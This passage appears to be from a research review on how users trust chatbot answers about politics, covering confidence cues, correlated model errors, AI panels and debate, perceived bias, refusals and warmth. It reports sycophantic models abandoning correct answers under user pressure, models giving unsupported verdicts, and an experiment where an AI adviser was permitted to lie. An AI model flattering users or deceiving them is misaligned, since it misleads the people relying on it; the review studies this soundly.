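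Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. This matters for politics because chatbots tend to answer political questions at length. A user could easily mistake a long account of a voting rule for a well-researched one.

In a further experiment, the explanations opened with language that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When that language matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to its real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording helped them tell the answers apart because it reflected the model's probabilities, which were higher for right answers.

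The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spread the models' confidence as evenly as possible from low to high, so the wording could vary widely between answers. A chatbot that is highly confident about nearly everything would sound the same on nearly every answer. Participants also knew little about most of the exam subjects and had no side to defend. Some of the trivia questions were about politics, but they had agreed answers. On a contested question, a partisan may attribute a hedge to bias or cowardice.

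It is also doubtful that models' confidence tracks the truth well enough on contested political facts. The models that DeVerna and colleagues tested often gave verdicts even when they lacked the evidence, so a display that treated giving a verdict as a sign of confidence would have shown confidence where users most needed a warning. Developers could check for this problem in advance by grading a model's answers to political claims and comparing its stated confidence on the right and wrong ones, separately for claims that favour each party. If a model were overconfident mainly when it endorsed claims that suit one side, its confidence figures would mislead the partisans already inclined to believe those claims.

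## Experiments that show disagreement between models or viewpoints

A confidence figure comes from the same model whose answer is in doubt. Products can also warn users by showing disagreement. They can display several models' answers side by side or set out opposing views in a single answer. They can also reveal a conflict within one system, for instance when a chatbot's search results contradict what the model learned in training. Conflict between models or within a system suggests that the answer may be wrong, but opposing views show only that people disagree, which they often do even about political facts that the evidence has settled.

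Only one of the main experiments on displays of disagreement used contested facts and measured whether people reached the right answer, and it had 68 participants. The others asked about quiz questions, predictions about strangers, second-hand cars, or public issues on which nobody checked users' accuracy.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot the same question. A matching answer should reassure them less if the two chatbots make the same mistakes.

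Suppose two chatbots each label 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims "true", and a user asks both about 100 true claims and 100 false ones. If their errors are independent, both accept 64 of the true claims (80% of 80) and 4 of the false ones (20% of 20). About 94% of the claims that both accept are true, compared with 80% of the claims that a single chatbot accepts. But chatbots are trained on much the same web pages, so if one accepts a false claim, the other is more likely to accept it too.

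Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the chatbots accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table applies the same correlation to errors on true claims.

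| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept, of 100 | True claims both accept, of 100 | Chance that a claim both accept is true | Share of one chatbot's false acceptances that the other exposes by disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 64 | 94% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 68.8 | 89% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 16.8 | 76.8 | 82% | 16% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 0% |

With a correlation of 1, the second chatbot adds no information. When the two chatbots disagree, a claim in this example is as likely to be true as false, so the user should return to their starting estimate and look for better evidence.

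Gorbett and colleagues measured how much errors overlap across 15 open-weight models. Errors in the models' written answers had a correlation of only about 0.25, yet up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, partly because each model made many errors. Pairing models from different families helped little. With classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. For a user who wants a second opinion, the second chatbot's accuracy therefore matters more than which company made it.

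*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistakes. Each error is the distance between a forecast and the outcome, so a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

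*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but checking one model against another will catch a smaller share of them.

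In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, every model except Gemini gave Arizona's older deadline for fixing a ballot signature. A voter who checked ChatGPT's answer against Claude's would have seen the same wrong deadline twice. Asking more models may not solve this problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite work in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

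### Panels of one, three and five AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to several AIs at once. The study had 260 crowd workers make 50 predictions each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet someone again. They guessed, saw advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and then guessed again.

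Three AIs helped more than one AI did on two of the tasks. Final accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and on the dating task it was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

The number of AIs had little effect on how readily people followed them, but agreement among the AIs had a large effect. Each cell below gives the two reliance ratios, first for switching to a correct majority and then for holding firm against a wrong one.

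| AIs on the panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| three, unanimous | 90% / 21% | 54% / 42% | 59% / 32% |
| three, split 2–1 | 46% / 60% | 31% / 75% | 37% / 65% |
| five, unanimous | 99% / 20% | 68% / 58% | 63% / 44% |
| five, split 4–1 | 80% / 51% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 62% |
| five, split 3–2 | 31% / 68% | 22% / 84% | 24% / 67% |

One dissenter on a panel of three made people much less willing to switch to the majority's answer, but no better at telling right majorities from wrong ones. On the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched 90% of the time when the panel was right and 79% when it was wrong. With one dissenter, they switched 46% of the time when the majority was right and 40% when it was wrong. On the other two tasks, people followed wrong majorities on these panels about as often as right ones.

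Following a panel of models when they agree and resisting it when they disagree is still a sensible rule if panels that agree are right more often, as they were here. The rule would fail on a political claim that most models get wrong.

When five AIs split 3–2, people's answers were no more accurate after the advice than before it. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, which some participants complained of. But such splits may also occur mostly on hard cases, where the majority's answer is of little help. People became less confident after these splits on two of the three tasks, which is reasonable when advisers disagree.

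The AIs were less independent than they looked, because all were simple prediction programs built from the same 500 cases. Some participants still treated a majority as a vote, and one wrote, "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring." In a further test with 88 people, giving the AIs human faces and names did not change how much participants relied on them. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because anyone can copy an AI cheaply, a manipulator could create an "artificial majority".

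People may resist a majority of AI agents more when the question is political. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an experiment on social issues with no right answers, in which users did not take agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability. Contested political facts fall between that experiment's setting and Tsuchiya and Baba's own, because they have right answers but people also take sides on them.

### Two AIs at a quiz tournament

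*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to an AI answer 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even when one of the AIs was right.

Mixed advice was most harmful when a team began with a wrong answer and one AI confirmed it. Teams rarely missed a correct AI answer overall, but in these cases they missed it 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

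Gor and colleagues call the first pattern confirmation bias, though some of it may be reasonable, since a team and an AI that agree outnumber the AI that disagrees. The pattern still suggests that showing partisans several answers is risky. If even one chatbot hedges or agrees, a user who wrongly believes that an election was stolen can dismiss the others as biased.

Agreement between two chatbots is better evidence that they are right when a question has many possible answers than when it is true-or-false. If both name the same obscure painter in a quiz, they are probably right, because there were many wrong painters to choose from. When both label a political claim "true", they may have made unrelated mistakes that match because there is only one wrong label.

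### Conflict inside one system

A single model's assessments can also conflict when they are based on different information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model made one assessment from a car's photographs, another from its written specifications, and an overall assessment from all the information. All participants saw the overall assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose cars so that the overall assessment was right 75% of the time, both when the separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed.

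| Separate assessments | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| agreed, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| conflicted, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 |
| conflicted, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 |

Seeing two assessments agree made people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect, but seeing them disagree had no effect. The agreement was weak evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had made agreement unrelated to accuracy and one model had produced both assessments.

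Ignoring the conflict did no harm in this experiment because conflict did not predict errors. It would do harm in a system where conflict does predict errors, and participants received no feedback that could have taught them whether it did. People do not always ignore conflict. The paper cites an experiment in which a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on an AI, whether or not the AI was right.

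*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. A political chatbot could similarly warn users only when its search results don't support its first answer. That would avoid the false reassurance, but users might still overlook the warning unless the chatbot explained what the conflict meant.

### Chatbots that present opposing views

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues built a chatbot that offered eight news articles about climate change (*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, 2026). Four articles took the mainstream view and four opposed it, two of them by alleging a secret plot. Participants read short summaries of at least four articles and then rated the chatbot.

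People who believe conspiracy theories trusted the chatbot more than others did, though the researchers had expected them to distrust it. In the first study, 84 Americans who scored high on general conspiracy belief gave it an average trust rating of 5.48 out of 7, and 93 who scored low gave it 4.39. The high scorers were no less likely to accept that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have contradicted their views. The second study therefore selected people by their belief in climate conspiracies. Trust averaged 5.54 among 23 believers and 4.54 among 35 others. The believers were also much more conservative, so the chatbot appealed to people across a political divide.

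These results don't show that balance caused participants' trust. Every participant used the same chatbot, after reading that such chatbots offer "a balanced selection of news items". People may have just liked the format, and Dubey and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which features mattered. The samples are small, especially the group of 23 climate believers. In the first study, people with high conspiracy belief spent less time on three of the four mainstream articles, so some may have approved of balance without giving both sides equal attention.

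The design could be criticized for false balance because it gave four articles each to a well-supported finding and a claim of a hoax. Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers in the hoax may have welcomed the equal mix because they often feel that the media ignore their views. The researchers come closest to treating the mix as a problem when they suggest that users might like some control over it, but a believer could use that control to ask for more articles about the hoax.

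In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a balanced chatbot with a reinforcing one that always agreed with the user and an opposing one that always disagreed. The balanced chatbot gave one argument for and one against the user's view each time. They had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection, a topic they chose because it has no definitive right answer.

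| Chatbot | Trust, out of 7 | Users who changed their stated position |
|---|---|---|
| balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| reinforcing | 5.17 | 33% |
| opposing | 4.56 | 59% |

The opposing chatbot was the least trusted but changed the most minds. The balanced chatbot earned significantly more trust than the opposing one, but not more than the one that flattered its users. A third of people changed position even after a chatbot agreed with everything they wrote, so some of the changes in every group probably came from people thinking the question over.

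The low trust in the opposing chatbot may also be partly due to the requirement that it disagree with whatever the user believed. When users came to agree with it, it switched sides, and some of them noticed. A chatbot that disagreed with users only when the evidence was against them might lose less trust.

Sangwan and Mäkitalo (2025), in *Context, Credibility, and Control*, tested another format, in which users debate the AI about social media posts that the system has flagged as misinformation. Of about 14 participants, 79% preferred the debate to an ordinary chatbot, and they rated it 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.3 for the chatbot. They also gave 4.6 to a list of sources sorted by political leaning. Participants enjoyed arguing with the AI even though it sometimes made up facts, so their enjoyment does not show that it informed them correctly. The study did not measure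 participants' accuracy.

### Two AIs debating Covid claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report the only experiment with contested facts and an answer key, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid and 34 sceptics, and asked both groups to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either copy. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

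Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser. Sceptics finished with 69.0% accuracy after debates and 64.3% after the single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

Because the single adviser was randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer, the experiment also comes close to directly testing whether people can spot a wrong answer backed by arguments and sources. When the adviser contradicted them, people who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 75% of the time, while people who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time. The difference suggests that people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though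 those who started out right may also have known more.

But few people would use a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and the published figures allow an estimate for more accurate ones. People ended with the right answer in about 84% of sessions in which the single adviser argued for the truth, and in 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, about 79% of their final answers would be right, compared with 70% after debate. The single adviser would do better than debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. For sceptics, the group that debate is most meant to reach, the threshold is lower, at roughly 63%, though that estimate rests on 34 people.

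Debate makes a bad AI less harmful and a good AI less helpful, because someone always argues the other side.

### Balance or a verdict

Supporters of balance can argue that an accurate answer is useless to someone who won't believe it. A user who dismisses a chatbot's verdicts as biased can still weigh an argument on its merits. Chatbots also make mistakes, and people in the headline experiments followed wrong verdicts almost as readily as right ones. The opposing case gives users something to test the answer against, as it did in the Covid debates. On open questions, such as the one about low-skilled wages, a balanced answer is the accurate one.

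Critics can reply that when a fact is settled, an equal split misrepresents the evidence. Someone who reads four articles for a claim and four against it, and takes each at face value, will conclude that the question is open. The opposing case can also persuade people. When Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories, belief in them rose by about 12 points, and a balanced chatbot would make some of the same arguments. Conspiracy believers may trust a balanced chatbot because it treats their theory as respectable, in which case a more accurate chatbot would lose that trust.

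The critics have the better case on well-known falsehoods. Models in the election audit refuted about nine in ten false claims, far above the accuracy at which a single adviser begins to outperform debate. Supporters have a stronger case on new or local rumours, where models could fall below that level. But users, and perhaps developers, won't know which kind of claim they are dealing with.

An answer can also include opposing evidence without giving it equal space. For example, it could give a firm verdict on immigration and jobs, then add the exception for teenagers' hours. This approach seems the most promising way to keep sceptical users without misleading them, but none of these experiments compared it with giving both sides equal space or giving only the verdict.

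### When a disagreement signal is justified

A signal that the AI may be wrong, like a confidence figure, is justified only if it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Developers can test this by having several models judge political claims that fact-checkers have already rated, then comparing the error rates when the models disagree and when they agree. In the used-car experiment, the two rates were the same by design. As with confidence figures, developers should run the test separately for claims that favour each party.

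A signal that experts disagree needs a different justification, which is that people who know the evidence reach different conclusions from it. Research on low-skilled wages meets that standard. A gap between Republicans and Democrats in a Gallup poll does not, because it measures who believes a claim, not how well the evidence supports it. Politicians can create a partisan gap on any subject by repeating a falsehood, so a chatbot that treated such gaps as disagreement about the evidence would reward them for it. A chatbot should also apply the same standard to both parties. If it adds an opposing view to a well-supported claim that suits Democrats, it should do the same for an equally well-supported claim that suits Republicans.

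Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for claims that nobody has rated yet. They present a claim and its opposite to each model separately. A model that accepts both is wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. With the models' tendency to say "yes" removed, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It misses errors that models make consistently. If two models have learned the same popular falsehood, each will accept it and reject its opposite, and their agreement will look the same as agreement on a true claim.

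## Experiments on perceived political bias, warmth and refusal

Users judge the chatbot itself as well as the links, confidence figures and second opinions added to its answers. They may think it favors the other party, enjoy its friendliness, or resent it for dodging a question. In experiments, changing these impressions has mostly raised or lowered acceptance of AI answers overall, and several of the experiments included no wrong answers.

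### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject. These included the claims that every job an immigrant takes means one less job for a citizen, that rent control improves affordable housing, and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Another, that the government should cut spending as a struggling household does, is partly a judgement about policy. Of the 2,414 people first recruited, 93% held at least one of these misconceptions. The final sample of 2,144 then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

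Just before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, and that this might cause "subtle biases" against their own side. Another quarter read a reworded version that added facts about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A photograph showed him with a politician from the other party.

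| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement with the misconception, on a 0–4 scale | Loss of belief change |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.20 | |
| training data favour the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| the same, with Altman's links to that party | −0.86 | 28% |

The last quarter of participants read that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction. Both partisan warnings weakened the correction significantly more than this general warning did, so the allegation of partisan bias mattered more than the reminder that AI can be wrong.

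The strongest warning also made people less likely to give up a misconception entirely. Among those who had held theirs strongly, 34.4% did so without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest one. General trust in AI as a source of reliable information fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and willingness to let AI challenge one's opinions again fell by 0.20. The effect on the economic belief itself was 0.22, so measuring only trust would have understated the warning's effect.

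Even the 28% may be too low. Everyone in the study had just endorsed a misconception, and some would probably have endorsed it less strongly if simply asked again, but the study had no group that tested this. If 0.3 points of the 1.20-point drop would have happened without the conversation, then the conversation changed beliefs by 0.90 points without a warning and by 0.56 with the strongest one, a loss of 38%.

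### Why most of the correction survived

On either estimate, people who had just read that the chatbot was biased against them still changed their views well over half as much as people who had not. The most likely reason is that the chatbot gave arguments, which people can weigh without trusting whoever makes them. For example, someone can see the point of the argument that immigrants also spend money, and so create demand for other workers, even if a partisan makes it.

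The warned participants also kept listening to the chatbot to some extent. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts, and found that people who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which gave the chatbot objections to answer. They were not detectably more dismissive.

The warnings were also mild. They came from researchers rather than a party leader, and the text quoted above is hedged. Between 20% and 24% of participants could not correctly recall what bias, if any, they had read about. Adding Altman's photograph and donations changed the result by only 0.07 points, which suggests that more facts about the company would have added little. Open hostility might have a larger effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an earlier experiment on the Affordable Care Act in which uncivil language and a reminder of people's party loyalties cut the effect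 of policy information from 6 percentage points to 3.

### Whether the discount was a mistake

The size of the discount was not unreasonable. Suppose a Republican is 70% sure that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for native-born workers, and believes that ChatGPT denies 90% of false claims and 15% of true ones. A denial should lower this person's confidence to 28%. If a warning makes that 42-point drop 28% smaller, their confidence falls only to about 40%. That would be the correct response if they now think ChatGPT denies 26% of true claims that the left dislikes, rather than 15%. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT's training data lean left could sensibly suspect a rate that high.

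The warnings weakened corrections whether or not the misconception fitted the participant's own party. This effect is harder to defend when the correction goes against ChatGPT's supposed side because, as with the left-leaning and right-leaning headline bots, a source should be more convincing when it argues against its own side. For example, a Democrat who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves should find a supposedly right-leaning ChatGPT especially believable when it argues that they don't. Some participants seem to have assumed that if ChatGPT was biased against their party, it was unreliable about everything. This result is less certain than the main one because the groups were smaller, and participants may not have known which party a claim about trade deficits or rent control was supposed to suit.

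Discounting a chatbot's arguments can leave people worse informed even when it is reasonable to do so. It did here because the chatbot was defending the view that most economists hold. The researchers had deliberately slanted what participants read about ChatGPT. Each fact about Altman was true, but Democrats and Republicans read opposite selections of these facts about the same model. Politicians can select facts in the same way. Republicans who read no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, and the warnings raised Democrats' suspicion to about the same level.

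The chatbot always argued for the economists' view, so the experiment could detect underreliance but not any protection against errors. Arguing more might help users when the chatbot is wrong.

### Labels that name AI as the author

An earlier paper, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), reports two experiments that did include false material. They showed news headlines, not all of them political, to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Half of the headlines in the first experiment were true. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average, about a third of the effect of labelling false headlines "false". The drop was similar whether headlines were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them, which amounts to a mild blanket dismissal.

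The label lowered ratings because readers took it to mean that AI had written the whole article unsupervised. When Altay and Gilardi told readers that AI had only polished the style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label made no detectable difference. When they said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as one with no explanation. Without any label, readers rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. In the first experiment, the label lowered ratings by 0.21 points.

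A chatbot's user already knows that an AI wrote the answer, so labeling it as AI-written would add no information. The experiments are more relevant to AI text that people see elsewhere, such as summaries in a news feed. A developer who wants readers to doubt false claims there would do better to label those claims.

### Slant that both parties see

In another study, people perceived political bias in AI answers without being warned about it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left lean in models from seven of the eight companies.

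In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), raters judged anonymous answers, so Grok's anti-woke reputation could not influence them. They perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a lean four times that of Google's. xAI, the maker of Grok, ranked second for perceived slant. Grok's reputation can influence people in ordinary use, and a conservative who trusts Grok because of its owner may be accepting answers that would look left-leaning without the name. All these models are now out of date, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

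Most people who read no warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. This is compatible with the ratings Westwood and his colleagues collected, because they showed people answers side by side and asked them to look for slant, whereas someone chatting with one model has nothing to compare it with.

When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users, particularly Republicans, saw less slant. Users also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the model. The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. For the death penalty, one of the 30 topics, neutrality is an improvement because the dispute is largely about values and a one-sided answer leaves out half of it.

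On a settled fact, the same instruction could produce false balance, and users might well rate an answer like Claude's in 2024 about election fraud in Georgia as neutral. The study can't show whether they would, because its questions were mostly about values and it had no answer key. Hall told Harrison that users may see a statement of fact as bias, and that neutrality is "not a panacea".

Appearing balanced can also discourage users from checking an AI's answers. In interviews reported in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), most users of a voting-advice chatbot thought it compared the parties fairly, and few questioned its claims. Most knew that chatbots make mistakes, but they had accepted its recommendations at face value until the subject of errors came up.

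### Refusing to answer

A company that fears accusations of bias can have its chatbot decline to answer political questions, as Gemini often did during the 2024 British election. No published experiment seems to have tested how such refusals affect what people believe. A user who gets no answer may look up the answer elsewhere, keep their old belief, or conclude that the company is hiding something, and these outcomes affect the accuracy of the user's beliefs very differently.

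The closest evidence comes from a study that deliberately excluded politics. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and physics. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, two or four refusals, and half of the remaining answers were wrong. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, but more satisfying than refusals. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when participants saw two refusals, but made no clear difference when they saw four.

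Nahar and colleagues found that people did not trust a chatbot's other answers more when it sometimes refused, though they had wondered whether refusals would make it seem more careful. Participants were right not to, because the refusals had replaced right and wrong answers in equal numbers, and half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. A chatbot that declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong would deserve more trust on the rest. For example, if it would have answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, but declined 20, including 12 it would have got wrong, it would be right on 72 of the 80 it answered, or 90%. Users would need another way to learn that it was declining those questions, since the refusals alone evidently don't suggest it.

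Refusing could leave people better informed if the chatbot is wrong often enough. In the headline experiment by He and colleagues, the estimated break-even accuracy was about 45%. Above that rate, answering does more good than harm on average, assuming a refusal leaves beliefs unchanged. The estimate gives no extra weight to errors that keep someone from voting, and where such errors are possible, a link to the election office is safer than a guess. It also leaves out any suspicion that a refusal arouses. A chatbot that refused to discuss one party's scandals but not the other's would give users good reason to think it biased.

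### Chatbots that break with their party

Users can also lose trust in a chatbot that behaves less like a partisan than they expect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and in either role it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others. The table compares each version with the one that spoke as a member of the participant's party and agreed with them.

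| Chatbot | Gap in warmth towards the two parties, on a 0–100 scale | Satisfaction, on a 1–5 scale | Trust in AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

Participants initially rated their own party about 47 points warmer than the other. An unexpected ally from the other party narrowed that gap by about a tenth, mainly because people warmed to the other side. An unexpected critic from their own party also narrowed it, because people cooled towards their own side. The effect of the opponent who disagreed disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified its stance. People's positions on the issue did not change, and nearly all the effects had faded after a month.

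Disagreement alone can't explain the lost trust. Participants lost more trust when a chatbot playing a political opponent agreed with them than when it disagreed, even though they found the conversation much more pleasant. The wording of the trust question may explain this. Before the conversation, it asked whether people trusted AI to represent someone's views fairly and accurately. If participants still had that in mind afterwards, they could reasonably have given a lower trust rating to a "Republican" that sounded like a Democrat, because they were judging how well the chatbot played its part rather than whether to believe it. Kim and colleagues had not planned the trust analysis in advance, and the conversations were about positions, so there were no right answers to accept.

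The result still suggests a risk in trying to reach partisans through a chatbot from their own side, because they may stop trusting it when it confirms a fact they dislike.

### Flattery

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people most liked the baseline chatbot, which sided with their party and agreed with them. Companies have an obvious incentive to build something similar. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them, can make even an unbiased person too sure of a false belief.

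*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how a flattering chatbot picks examples that fit whatever the user has said, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the evidence. If a chatbot confirms 90% of the claims its users seem to believe, whether true or false, its "yes" is worthless as evidence, and a user who is 60% sure should stay at 60%. But if that user thinks the chatbot confirms only 15% of false claims, they will go to 90%, and to 98% after a further example that seems independent. The user can make this mistake about the chatbot without being biased or wanting the claim to be true.

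Ding and colleagues suspect that people word political questions in ways that invite agreeable answers. If so, chatbots can have this effect without knowing a user's politics.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides the best comparison of flattering and candid AI answers. The study gave GPT-5.4-mini either no instructions or one of three sets (put accuracy before agreement, be gently agreeable, or agree almost regardless). In an automated test, a simulated user then kept pressing the model to adopt a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the version with no instructions 60%, the gently agreeable version 45%, and the most agreeable version 9%. All four scored between 53% and 54% on exam questions without any pressure, so they differed in how readily they gave way.

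Two hundred Americans then each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it less than the ordinary model (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5). Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary model on any of these ratings, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users most of the time. A developer who chose a version by these ratings would have had no reason to pick the extremely flattering one, but would have rejected the most accurate one.

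This doesn't prove that people prefer false answers, because the proposals had no right answers and participants never saw the test in which the flattering versions gave in. The accuracy-first version may also have been curt, since its instructions changed its tone as well as how readily it agreed. If so, developers could soften its tone without making it less accurate.

Participants changed their rating of the proposal in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. But they lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary model. Becoming a little less certain about an open policy question may be good, even if it is unpleasant. Flattery seems to have the opposite effect. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot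 made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

### Warmth and trust when the chatbot is wrong

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's friendliness separately from whether it agreed with the user. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions on nonpolitical subjects, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot displayed its answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some participants saw answers in plain language, while others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". All participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

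People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the plain one's, even with a search button beside the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues estimated that warmth multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1 for wrong answers and by a similar amount, 1.9, for right ones. A person who would have accepted half of the plain chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. They stress the result for wrong answers because it was statistically significant (p = 0.030), whereas the increase for right answers just missed the threshold (p = 0.057). Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree in general, with no sign that they became worse or better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

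Whether people checked answers depended on the person, and warmth made no detectable difference. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never opened any. Opening them did not make people measurably more accurate, probably because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results mislead. A political rumour often repeated on partisan sites would present a similar problem.

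The experiment also measured people's general trust in chatbots, but only after the task, when the answers they had seen could already have affected it. People with more trust were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Across all six questions, they were no more accurate than anyone else. With a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, they would have been more accurate overall, but only because it would have been wrong less often. They would still have been the most likely to accept its errors. Developers can increase this kind of trust with emojis, agreement or neutral phrasing, none of which helps users identify wrong answers.

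## Experiments with repeated use and feedback

People who use a chatbot every day could learn from its mistakes when to believe it, however friendly or neutral it sounds. Most of the experiments described so far could not test this because they lasted one session and participants seldom learned whether the AI had been right. A few others followed people over many answers or several weeks. People adjusted their trust in an AI when they were promptly told the right answers. In the largest set of experiments, their trust did not change measurably without this feedback. Only one of these studies used political material, and its chatbot was almost never wrong.

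### Advisers with a track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the water in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool. People answered 30 questions alone, discussed five of them with an adviser, and answered those five again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. Each adviser argued for an assigned answer, and the AI had permission to lie.

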